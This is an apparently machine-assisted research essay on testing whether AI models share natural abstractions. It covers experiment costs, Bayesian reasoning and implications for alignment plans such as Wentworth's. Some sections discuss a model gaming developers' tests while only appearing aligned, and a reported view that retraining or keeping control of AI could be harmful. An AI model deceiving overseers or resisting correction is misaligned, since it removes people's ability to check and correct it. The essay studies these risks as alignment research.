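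The first model's internal arrangement of the eight directions was better evidence that it had learned the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to place eight items on a ring, the true order best fitted the model's average activations. Jerpelea used only text from before the variable first moved, because traces of a previous direction could otherwise have created the ring by themselves. In the control model, the true order ranked far from the top. The first model had therefore learned an invented relationship from text that looked like ordinary English.

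A summarisation chain would almost certainly miss it, because Jerpelea deliberately chose directions that were hard to notice, and a summary would describe whatever the document seemed to be about. A fairer test would plant something that a model could put into words, such as the invented law for flasks. The records could be letters, laboratory notes and accident reports, and some of the flasks could burst for unrelated reasons. The experimenter could add such complications one at a time to find the point at which the summaries stop conveying the law, and check whether the models' activations still contain it.

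## What each test costs and how far it should move belief

At November 2026 prices, a summarisation study as large as the published ones costs about $1,500 in computing. The controls that would make its result informative raise the cost roughly twentyfold, mostly because they need people's time.

### The bill for 100,000 summaries

Suppose an experimenter runs 5 models on 200 source texts for 20 steps and repeats each chain 5 times. That takes 100,000 calls (single requests to a model), or 20,000 per model. Perez and colleagues made about 90,000 calls in their study of repeated rewriting.

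Companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates one token with about 0.75 English words, so a 2,000-word source is about 2,670 tokens and a 100-word summary about 130. If the prompt adds 100 tokens to each call, the model reads about 7,200 tokens over a whole chain and writes about 2,670.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies bill this as output. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users can't turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6.2 models. The amount of reasoning can affect the cost of a call more than the model's list price does. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, which cost 0.09 cents at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.4 cents at the highest. Short summaries shouldn't need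 much reasoning, so 500 reasoning tokens per call is a plausible guess. That would raise the output to about 12,670 tokens per chain.

The five models could be Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (each $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), Gemini 4 Neon ($3 and $15), GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 and $10) and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ($1.50 and $4.50). Two of them come from OpenAI, which lets the experimenter check whether related models agree more. With 1,000 chains per model, the total is

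7.2 × $22.50 + 12.67 × $109.50 ≈ $1,550

where $22.50 and $109.50 are the sums of the five input and output prices. Without any reasoning the bill would be about $450, and with 2,000 reasoning tokens per call it would be about $4,800.

The calls cost less if the experimenter can wait for the results. Anthropic halves its charges for requests it can process in batches, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 40% discount for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours. Each step of a chain needs the previous one, but the experimenter can send the same step of every chain together, so twenty rounds would take a week at most. A small model costs far less. If GPT-6 Luna made all 100,000 calls with its reasoning turned off, the bill would be about $10 at OpenAI's September prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

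Five repeats are too few to measure how durable a particular fact is, because the estimated survival rate of a fact that survives half the time would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Averaging over 200 texts still gives a good estimate of how much the models agree overall. An experimenter who cared about individual facts could use the same budget to run 20 texts with 50 repeats each.

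### The labour of controls

Controls multiply the number of calls. Suppose the experimenter runs every chain on the original text, on a version with one crucial fact changed, on a version with the readings shuffled, and on the original with two other prompt wordings. These five conditions cost about $7,700.

People's time costs more. The hours below are rough assumptions, and they leave out the researchers who design and analyse the study.

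| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check the altered sources | 200 texts, 1 hour each | 200 |
| Check automatic counts of surviving facts | 500 summaries, 5 minutes each | 42 |
| Predict outcomes from a summary | 1,000 summaries, 3 readers each, 4 minutes per reader | 200 |
| Predict the same outcomes without a summary | 200 texts, 3 readers each, 4 minutes per reader | 40 |
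| Write human chains for comparison | 20 texts, 3 chains each, 20 steps, 5 minutes per step | 100 |

At an assumed $40 an hour, these 582 hours cost about $23,300, and the whole study about $31,000.

Language models can do much of the scoring if people check it first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automatic grader to score many reports by AI agents that had investigated a misaligned model. Two of the researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its judgements matched theirs. They then left the instructions unchanged and used the grader for every report. The same approach would work for counting facts, but it can't replace the readers, whose predictions show whether a summary is useful to a person.

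Perez and colleagues avoided this work by measuring only properties that software could score, such as toxicity and length. Scoring what a summary lets someone predict is harder to automate.

### What the other routes cost

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words. For Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main stage of training for 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The estimate excludes preparatory training and failed attempts, and some of the team's early runs degenerated into garbled text.

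Using the autoencoder can take more compute than training it. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining one activation for each token in all 200 sources would take about 270 million tokens, 100 times as many as one model's summaries in the basic study. Sampling 50 positions per source would reduce this to 5 million. The team considers it impractical to explain every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

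The cost of sparse autoencoders depends on how many a researcher trains. A dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B has about a billion weights. Training it on 8 billion tokens would take roughly 125 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed, including the time to run Llama. Training from three random starts at each of four layers would therefore take about 1,500 hours and cost $4,500, or less if the autoencoders shared recorded activations. These are estimates from the sizes of the networks, and a real project would also spend money on failed experiments.

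So the computing for interpretability doesn't cost vastly more than for summarisation, but interpretability also needs specialists, whose time probably costs far more than the processors. Shared tools reduce this extra cost, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made autoencoders for several open models.

Tests in small artificial worlds cost the least. A network with 64 activations per layer might have 200,000 weights, and training it on a billion symbols would take about 1/150,000 as much computation as one of those sparse autoencoders. Training should finish within hours on a single processor, even if it is very inefficient. The proposed chains of summaries about 48 synthetic languages would need more calls. With 40 test phrases, eight attempts at each phrase and 20 rounds, the student would translate 307,200 phrases for each summarising model. If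 each translation used 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, GPT-6 Luna could do them all for about $40.

The experimenter also avoids most of the labour listed in the table above, because software can compare every translation with the known answer. The hard part is inventing a world that is neither trivial nor too familiar to the models.

### Access

All five models in the costed study are closed, so if they agreed strikingly, an outside researcher could not check whether they computed with the same quantity. Replacing two of them with open models would make that check possible for those two.

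Closed models also limit what an experimenter can control or repeat. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature setting, so experimenters can't lower it to reduce randomness. OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, after which nobody outside the company could rerun a study that used them. Open models stay available to anyone who has kept a copy.

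### The likelihood ratio

How far a result should change somebody's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives the natural abstraction hypothesis a 50% chance (odds of 1:1), and the only alternative is that shared training data alone explains any agreement between models. They expect the models to agree with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if the alternative is. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.13, which raises their belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 53%.

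A controlled test might find agreement with probability 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if shared training is the only cause. The first probability is lower than before because strict controls sometimes reject real agreement, but the second has fallen much further. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.5, and a success raises belief from 50% to 78%.

| Test | Chance of agreement if the hypothesis is true | Chance of agreement from shared training alone | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
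|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Uncontrolled, with a quarter of agreements missed | 0.675 | 0.6 | 53% | 45% |
| Controlled | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% | 27% |

In the first row, disagreement moves belief much further than agreement does. An uncontrolled test might therefore seem useful for refuting the hypothesis, since models that disagree despite shared training data are unlikely to share natural abstractions.

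The second row shows why this rarely works. Suppose a tight length limit or random variation between chains hides a quarter of the agreement the test should have found, whichever explanation is true. The ratio for agreement stays the same because both probabilities fall by the same proportion. But disagreement now has a probability of 0.325 under the hypothesis and 0.4 under its rival, so it lowers belief only to 45%. An uncontrolled summarisation test can miss agreement in many ways, so disagreement is weak evidence too.

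Readers will disagree about these probabilities and about how likely the hypothesis was before the test. Someone who gave it a 10% chance would reach 11% after an uncontrolled success and 28% after a controlled one. A success also has more than two possible explanations. Models could agree because they share habits of summary writing, even if they had learned from different texts. The second probability should therefore be an average over all the rival explanations, weighted by how plausible each one is.

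An experimenter can measure part of the probability that models agree without a real abstraction by running the test on sources that contain no real relationship, such as the records with shuffled pressure readings. If the models still agree on a relationship for 30% of these sources, that probability can hardly be much below 0.3. Writing down all the probabilities before the study would also keep the experimenter from deciding afterwards that agreement was surprising.

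### Why more chains don't help much

Summarisation chains from the same models aren't independent, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied together. If shared training data made the models agree on the first 100 texts, it would probably make them agree on the next 100 as well. If ten results with a ratio of 1.125 were independent, their combined ratio would be about 3.2, nearly as good as one controlled test.

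Testing more texts only makes the estimated rate of agreement more precise. If the models agree on 80% of texts, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 texts and 0.4 points with 10,000. If both explanations predict a high rate, the extra precision favours neither. It would help if one predicted 80% and the other 85%, but neither makes predictions nearly that specific.

Extra chains reduce random misses, which makes disagreement more informative. In the table, they could move the second row towards the first, where disagreement lowers belief to 33% instead of 45%. They can't raise belief above 53% after agreement. Only making agreement less likely under the rival explanations can do that, for example by using a source that contradicts what the models expect or models trained on different texts.

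### The three routes compared

The costs below combine list prices with the assumptions above and leave out researchers' salaries.

| | Iterative summarisation | Looking inside models | Artificial worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost | $1,500 without controls, $31,000 with controls and human scoring | $1,700 for the main training of one natural language autoencoder, up to $4,500 for 12 sparse autoencoders | Under $100 for small networks or one model's chains about synthetic languages |
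| Access needed | Any model that can write text | The model's weights | Small networks trained for the purpose, or any model for synthetic languages |
| Main confound | Shared training text and writing habits | Similarity caused by the measure or by shared data | The designer put the abstraction there |
| Sub-claim tested | Convergence among language models, with some evidence on abstractability if readers test the summaries | Convergence, including whether models use what they represent | Convergence, or abstractability in simulations without a designed summary |
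| What success shows | With controls, that models extract the same useful information | With interventions, that models predict from the same quantity | That learners find a compact summary when one exists |
| What failure shows | Little, unless the test has already detected a known abstraction | That models don't share the quantity, or that the method looked in the wrong place | That these learners missed a summary known to exist |

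Tests in artificial worlds give the most information about convergence for the money, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can change one condition at a time, but they reveal the least about the real world. Summarisation is the only test that works on the most capable closed models with ordinary documents, which is a better reason to use it than its price.

### The case for a cheap pilot

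Someone who accepts all of this could still run the uncontrolled test first. With 20 texts instead of 200, the basic study costs about $155. It would show whether the chains settle, how much they vary between repeats and whether the length limit leaves enough to compare. It is much better to find a fault at that stage than after paying readers for hundreds of hours.

A pilot could also help researchers choose targets for interpretability. They can't explain every activation or train a probe for every concept, so they need a list of candidates. If every model's summaries of the flask records mention pressure, researchers could check whether the models use it to make predictions. Disagreement may be even more useful. If one model writes about pressure and another about stress, swapping activations could show whether they use different quantities or describe the same one differently.

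This list would leave out any abstraction that is hard to name in a short summary. Interpretability tools can also find candidates without such a list. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, natural language explanations of its activations suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. They doubt that they would have known to ask the right question in advance. Summaries are therefore one source of candidates among several, and are mainly useful where researchers can't yet run such tools.

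Some of the best controls are cheap enough to include from the start. Software can shuffle the pressure readings between flask records in seconds, so running 20 texts in both real and shuffled versions would need almost no extra labour and cost about $310. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of finding agreement on the real records but not on the shuffled ones is 0.8 under the hypothesis and 0.4 under its rivals. That result would then raise belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 67%, far more than 100,000 uncontrolled calls could.

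The experimenter should decide beforehand what to do after each possible result. If the models agree as much about the shuffled records as about the real ones, the flask study isn't ready for human readers and needs a new source or prompt. The main study should use new texts, because the experimenter will have adjusted the prompts and length limit to suit the pilot texts.

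## What a result could change in alignment strategy

Several plans for aligning AI systems would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. These plans depend on models having particular human concepts in a form people can find and rely on, but agreement between summaries is only indirect evidence of that.

### Pointing a system at a concept it already has

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth described how ordinary training might produce an aligned system. He observed that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could identify the part that represents those values. Concepts seem easier to locate in neural networks, where researchers have found that a single neuron, or a simple direction in the activations, can correspond to "tree". Wentworth attributed this to "tree" being a natural abstraction,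 and he thought networks might represent human values just as simply.

Wentworth's path to alignment has two stages. A model first learns to predict a large body of data and picks up a representation of human values along the way. Developers then train it on feedback about what people want. This feedback is always imperfect, because it records what somebody approved of rather than what is good for them. The hope is that the model will rely on the concept of human values it already has, instead of learning exactly how the developers collected the feedback. This requires feedback that is accurate enough to pick out the right concept but too noisy for the model to learn its flaws. Wentworth acknowledged that perhaps no feedback meets both conditions.

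He gave the first stage a 70% chance of success and the second a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. Together these imply a 7–14% chance that the whole plan works, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. Testing the hypothesis could therefore do little for the plan, since even proof that models have a simple representation of human values would raise its chance of success only to 10–20%. A controlled result with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, as in the earlier example, would raise the 70% to 89% and the plan's chance of success to 9–18%, but the test would have to be about human values instead of flasks.

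Wentworth's later plan depends less on luck. In *The Plan* (2023), researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to read a model's concepts reliably. They would then choose a concept that would make a good goal and rewrite the model to pursue it. He calls this last step "retargeting the search" because it assumes that the model contains a general process for finding ways to achieve goals, and that researchers could redirect it. He kept the same outline in *The Plan* (2025). *Convergence of abstractions*, by another group, describes a similar idea as far from sufficient for building a safe superintelligence, though possibly an important stage.

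### Translating what a model knows

A second use for shared concepts is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose a model accurately predicts which flasks will burst, and an engineer asks it whether the glass is cracked. Developers could train it to answer using flasks whose condition they already know. The model might learn to translate its knowledge of the glass into the engineer's terms, or it might learn to predict what a human inspector would say. The two approaches would score equally well in training and differ only when the inspector was wrong, perhaps because the crack was invisible. The engineer most needs a truthful answer in those cases.

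If the model and the engineer share the concept of a crack, the translation is simple and training has a better chance of finding it. If the model represents glass in a way that has no human counterpart, predicting the inspector may be easier than translating.

A summarisation test can't easily distinguish these cases, because models can write like people without sharing their concepts. *The Plan* similarly says that any method that expresses a model's concepts in ordinary language still needs someone to check that the concepts match what people mean by the words.

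### Handing decisions over

Trusting a model's idea of what is good would have the largest consequences. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general and possibly natural concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to AI systems is more likely to turn out well, and people could even do harm by keeping control or by retraining the systems to serve narrower human goals.

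But the concept may be only convergent, and could then match the human one in most situations but fail in high-stakes ones. The post leaves open which of these is true. One reader guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, while another argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people. On that view, human cultures would share an idea of good, but intelligent colony insects might not share it.

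### Gao's argument that either answer is useful

Alignment researcher Leo Gao argued in *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions* (2022) that the hypothesis is worth testing whether or not it is true. If it is true in practice, he reasoned, large models will learn faithful models of human values and the hardest version of ELK will not arise, so researchers could sidestep a large part of the alignment problem. If it is false, they will know to avoid a class of approaches that would fail.

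Gao wanted to know how the answer changes with model size. He asked for research on models' internal representations, and for experiments in toy environments on whether training favours predicting a human's answer over reporting the truth.

He was right that the question matters, but both halves of the argument need further assumptions. A positive answer avoids much of the problem only if values are among the shared concepts, if those concepts remain reliable when a system optimises for them, and if the system acts on them.

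A negative answer may rule out less than Gao suggests. A language model could learn the human concept of fairness from human writing even if no other kind of mind would develop it. The natural abstraction hypothesis would then be false for fairness, but pointing that model at its concept of fairness might still work. The approaches he had in mind need the system's concepts to match people's, and a match found only in systems trained on human text could be enough.

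### Agreement that fails under optimisation

The image classifiers described earlier agree with people about ordinary photographs, but tiny, deliberate changes can fool them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that classifiers can fail even without an attacker, because searching for the image that a classifier scores as most apple-like produces something that doesn't resemble what people mean by an apple. Similarly, a system that pursued a slightly wrong concept of good could produce outcomes that don't resemble what people mean by good.

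Small errors are not always dangerous. Let U(x) be how good an option x really is, and V(x) how good the model's concept makes it seem. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the system chooses the option with the highest V, the true value of its choice is within 2ε of the best available:

U(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − ε ≥ V(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε

Wentworth uses this result in *The Plan* to argue that approximate concepts are safe as long as the approximation holds everywhere. The danger comes from large errors in a few places, because optimisation selects for them.

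Suppose a model rates the safety of flask designs correctly except for one design in 10,000, and it rates these exceptions above all the others. An engineer generates designs at random and builds the one the model rates highest.

| Designs searched | Chance that the engineer builds a misjudged design |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

An inspector who checked the model's judgement on 100 random designs would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Similarly, a summarisation test on ordinary documents shows whether models agree on typical cases, but not what would happen if a capable system searched for the case that best fitted a concept.

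In the post's more hopeful example, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers whose remaining mistakes made sense to people. The post attributes this to their use of several image resolutions, but the method in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) also adds random noise to the images and combines predictions from several layers of the network, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains. Any of these could have contributed. Randomness can also cause standard attacks to miss a classifier's weaknesses, so apparent robustness is not good evidence that the classifier has learned the human concept.

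Some concepts survive strong optimisation. Wentworth's example is engineers trying to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If the radio signal has no mutual information with the secret, no analysis of the signal can recover anything about it. Ensuring only that the two are uncorrelated is weaker, because an adversary may still recover the secret with more complicated statistics. Wentworth hopes to find equally robust definitions for the concepts that alignment needs, but nobody has one for human values.

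### Physical concepts and human values

Wentworth has since narrowed his claim about values. In later comments, he wrote that he expects the *inputs* to human values (the things people care about, such as trees and other people) to be natural abstractions. He said his 70% estimate had referred to this claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he had raised it to at least 85%. He was agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions, and thought the main argument against this was how much values differ between cultures.

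The concepts a mind develops depend largely on what it has to deal with. One reader compared a sphere with the shape of the human body. Most civilisations would probably have a concept of a sphere. Aliens who had never met people would have no use for a concept of the human shape, but they would soon develop one if they had to deal with us. Human values could be similar, because any system that has to predict people would benefit from representing what they value.

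Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AIs and humans to agree less about concepts that depend on the mind using them. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons much like ours. But what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and he thinks human values depend on human minds in the same way. Wentworth replied that, to predict people, an AI could still learn what they find easy to understand, although it would not use the concept in its own thinking as they do.

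A reader of *The Plan* (2025) made a related objection. Concepts such as love and humour may be less natural for an AI than for people, and how people's values would change with more learning and reflection also depends on how human minds work. A model could therefore agree with people's present judgements but extend them to new situations very differently.

Stress in a glass flask is a much more favourable test case than fairness or consent, because it doesn't depend on who is thinking about it and an experimenter can check predictions by measuring it. Agreement between models about stress would therefore be weak evidence that they share a human concept of fairness or consent.

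### Having a concept without acting on it

A system could have a perfect concept of human values without trying to promote them. A poker player who knows exactly what the other players want uses that knowledge to take their money. A model could likewise learn what its developers want and use this only to pass their tests.

Wentworth expected deception to be the main way alignment by default would fail. The deception need not be intentional, because developers who try many systems and keep those that seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behaviour. He also wrote that developers would have no sure way to tell whether a system was aligned, since having such a test would already solve most of the problem.

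A summarisation test doesn't measure motivation. A model that summarises a report of a fraud may explain clearly who suffered and why the act was wrong, but this is weak evidence of what the model would do with access to the same bank accounts.

### More capable models

There is a good argument that some abstractions would remain useful to far more capable systems. In a passage quoted in *The Plan*, Nate Soares of MIRI points out that even a superintelligence would need something equivalent to energy to make long-range predictions about a box of gas, unless it knew the starting conditions almost perfectly.

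The argument is weaker when extra detail does improve predictions. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that larger minds may track things in more detail than human minds can handle. For example, a very capable model might use thousands of microscopic flaws in the glass to predict when a flask will burst. It would predict this better than an engineer could, but it might not use the engineer's concept of the glass's strength.

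Changes in training could also weaken agreement. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories. If so, later systems that learn more from their own experience may have less in common with us. Similarly, one commenter on representational convergence argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, can reinforce early accidents, so there is less reason to expect different models to converge.

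The trend across models is more informative than any single result. If agreement kept rising with capability under the same controls, that would be some evidence that the trend will continue. A fall in agreement would be an early warning, unless the more capable models had just found other good ways to summarise the same source.

### The dispute over the research programme

Researchers who think the hypothesis is important disagree about whether Wentworth's programme is a good way to investigate it. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that alignment is much easier if AI systems share human concepts. But they were concerned that Wentworth had not produced any major experiments almost two years after announcing his project to test the hypothesis. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the question.

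They also identified gaps in the theory that matter for alignment. One is that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. Suppose one model stores a concept plainly and another scrambles it in a way nobody can undo in practice. In information-theoretic terms, both models contain the same abstraction, but people could not translate between them.

Another gap is that the definitions depend on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either reveals which side the other is on. Describing the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them would remove this redundancy. Wentworth replied that interactions in the physical world are local, which strongly favours some descriptions over others. He agreed that the theory still had to explain how minds represent abstractions.

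He replied to the point about the lack of experiments that it is easy to measure something other than what one intended, and hardest to avoid this for the details he was still unsure about. He had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but he prioritised finding the right theory quickly over producing evidence that would persuade others. The risk of measuring the wrong thing is especially serious for summarisation because of shared writing habits.

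Soares's review was more critical. He shared the hope of finding concepts that people and superintelligences would both use, but he thought Wentworth had oversold his technical claims. One theorem he examined applied only to infinitely many variables, so it could not explain an abstraction such as "window" in a world with finitely many windows. He thought somebody could probably repair the theorem. The later work on natural latents allows for small errors in finite systems, which answers part of this objection.

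One of the three critics later wrote that the criticisms still stood and regretted not conveying how much less optimistic they were than Wentworth. By then, people seemed to be discussing natural abstractions less, but the possible reasons are not evidence against the hypothesis. They include Wentworth writing less about the topic and no longer mentoring in a training programme for new researchers, and other research areas attracting more interest.

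In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes training networks with different architectures on real-world data, ideally images or video, and looking for what their internal representations have in common. He says researchers still don't know how networks represent the structure of their environment, so they can't yet specify what form these common features would take.

### After a positive result

How confident somebody needs to be before acting depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that a research project is worth funding if the hypothesis is at least 60% likely, but handing over important decisions would require 99%, because a mistake could be disastrous and irreversible. In the earlier example, a controlled success raised belief from 50% to 78%, which is enough to fund the research but far from enough to hand over the decisions. Going from 50% to 99%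 would take a likelihood ratio of 99, about 28 times that of the controlled success.

If a controlled experiment succeeds, a laboratory might reasonably move some researchers to methods for finding and translating models' concepts, because those methods are more likely to work if models share many human concepts. It could also use the summaries to choose which concepts to look for first. Success would strengthen the case for more expensive tests, such as training models on datasets that share no documents.

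An uncontrolled success would justify much less. It could suggest concepts to examine, but it should barely affect how a laboratory divides its budget.

Neither result should affect whether a company deploys a model or lets it act without human approval. Those decisions depend on what the model does when it has tools, faces pressure or has an opportunity to cause harm. Several models writing the same summary doesn't show how any of them would behave in those situations, so it isn't a reason to relax safeguards.

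### After a negative result

If the models disagree and the same procedure has not yet detected a known abstraction, such as the bias of a die, the result should change only the design of the next test.

If the procedure has already passed that check, researchers could reasonably examine the models' internals where their summaries differ. They might also rely less on plans that depend on many concepts matching without special effort. Gao suggested working on changing models' architecture to encourage natural abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that if systems don't share human concepts by default, more effort should go into making them use such concepts.

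A negative result could also affect how people use summaries to supervise AI systems, whatever it implies about the hypothesis. Suppose two models summarise the same safety records, and readers of one summary expect a flask to burst while readers of the other expect it to survive. A supervisor who often saw this should stop relying on a single model's summary and check the records when summaries conflict.

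Disagreement between the models' summaries would not justify abandoning interpretability or every plan that points a system at a learned concept. The models may share concepts that their summaries omit, and a plan for one model doesn't require all models to share the concept. Two models could also have different concepts of a flask and both behave well, so disagreement doesn't show that a model is dangerous and isn't a sufficient reason to stop a deployment.

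### A result that would matter more

An experiment that used a model's concept as a goal would be much more relevant to alignment. It could start with the simulated flasks.

1. Researchers train several models on different kinds of data, for example video of flasks being heated for one and instrument readings for another. They use interventions to find what each model represents when it predicts that a flask will survive.
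2. A search program generates flask designs and selects the one that best fits this representation, first from 100 designs, then from 10,000, then from a million.
3. The simulator tests whether the selected flasks really survive.
4. The researchers repeat the experiment with larger models.

If the selected flasks kept surviving as the search grew, across models with different training, the concept would have passed a test that summaries can't provide. Researchers could then try retargeting a simple agent in a simulation so that it pursued the concept as its goal. They could also move on to a concept closer to human values, such as consent. People, rather than a simulator, would then have to judge the selected cases. This would be slower, and it would be less reliable because a strong search might find situations that merely look like consent.

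Success with flasks would not justify a handover, because the test would involve neither human values nor a system with reasons to deceive. Failure could be more immediately useful. If the search found flasks that a model represented as safe but that burst in the simulator, researchers would know that this representation was unsafe to use as a goal, even if the model's summaries agreed closely with everyone else's. They would then have a specific approach to avoid, which is what Gao hoped to gain from a negative answer.
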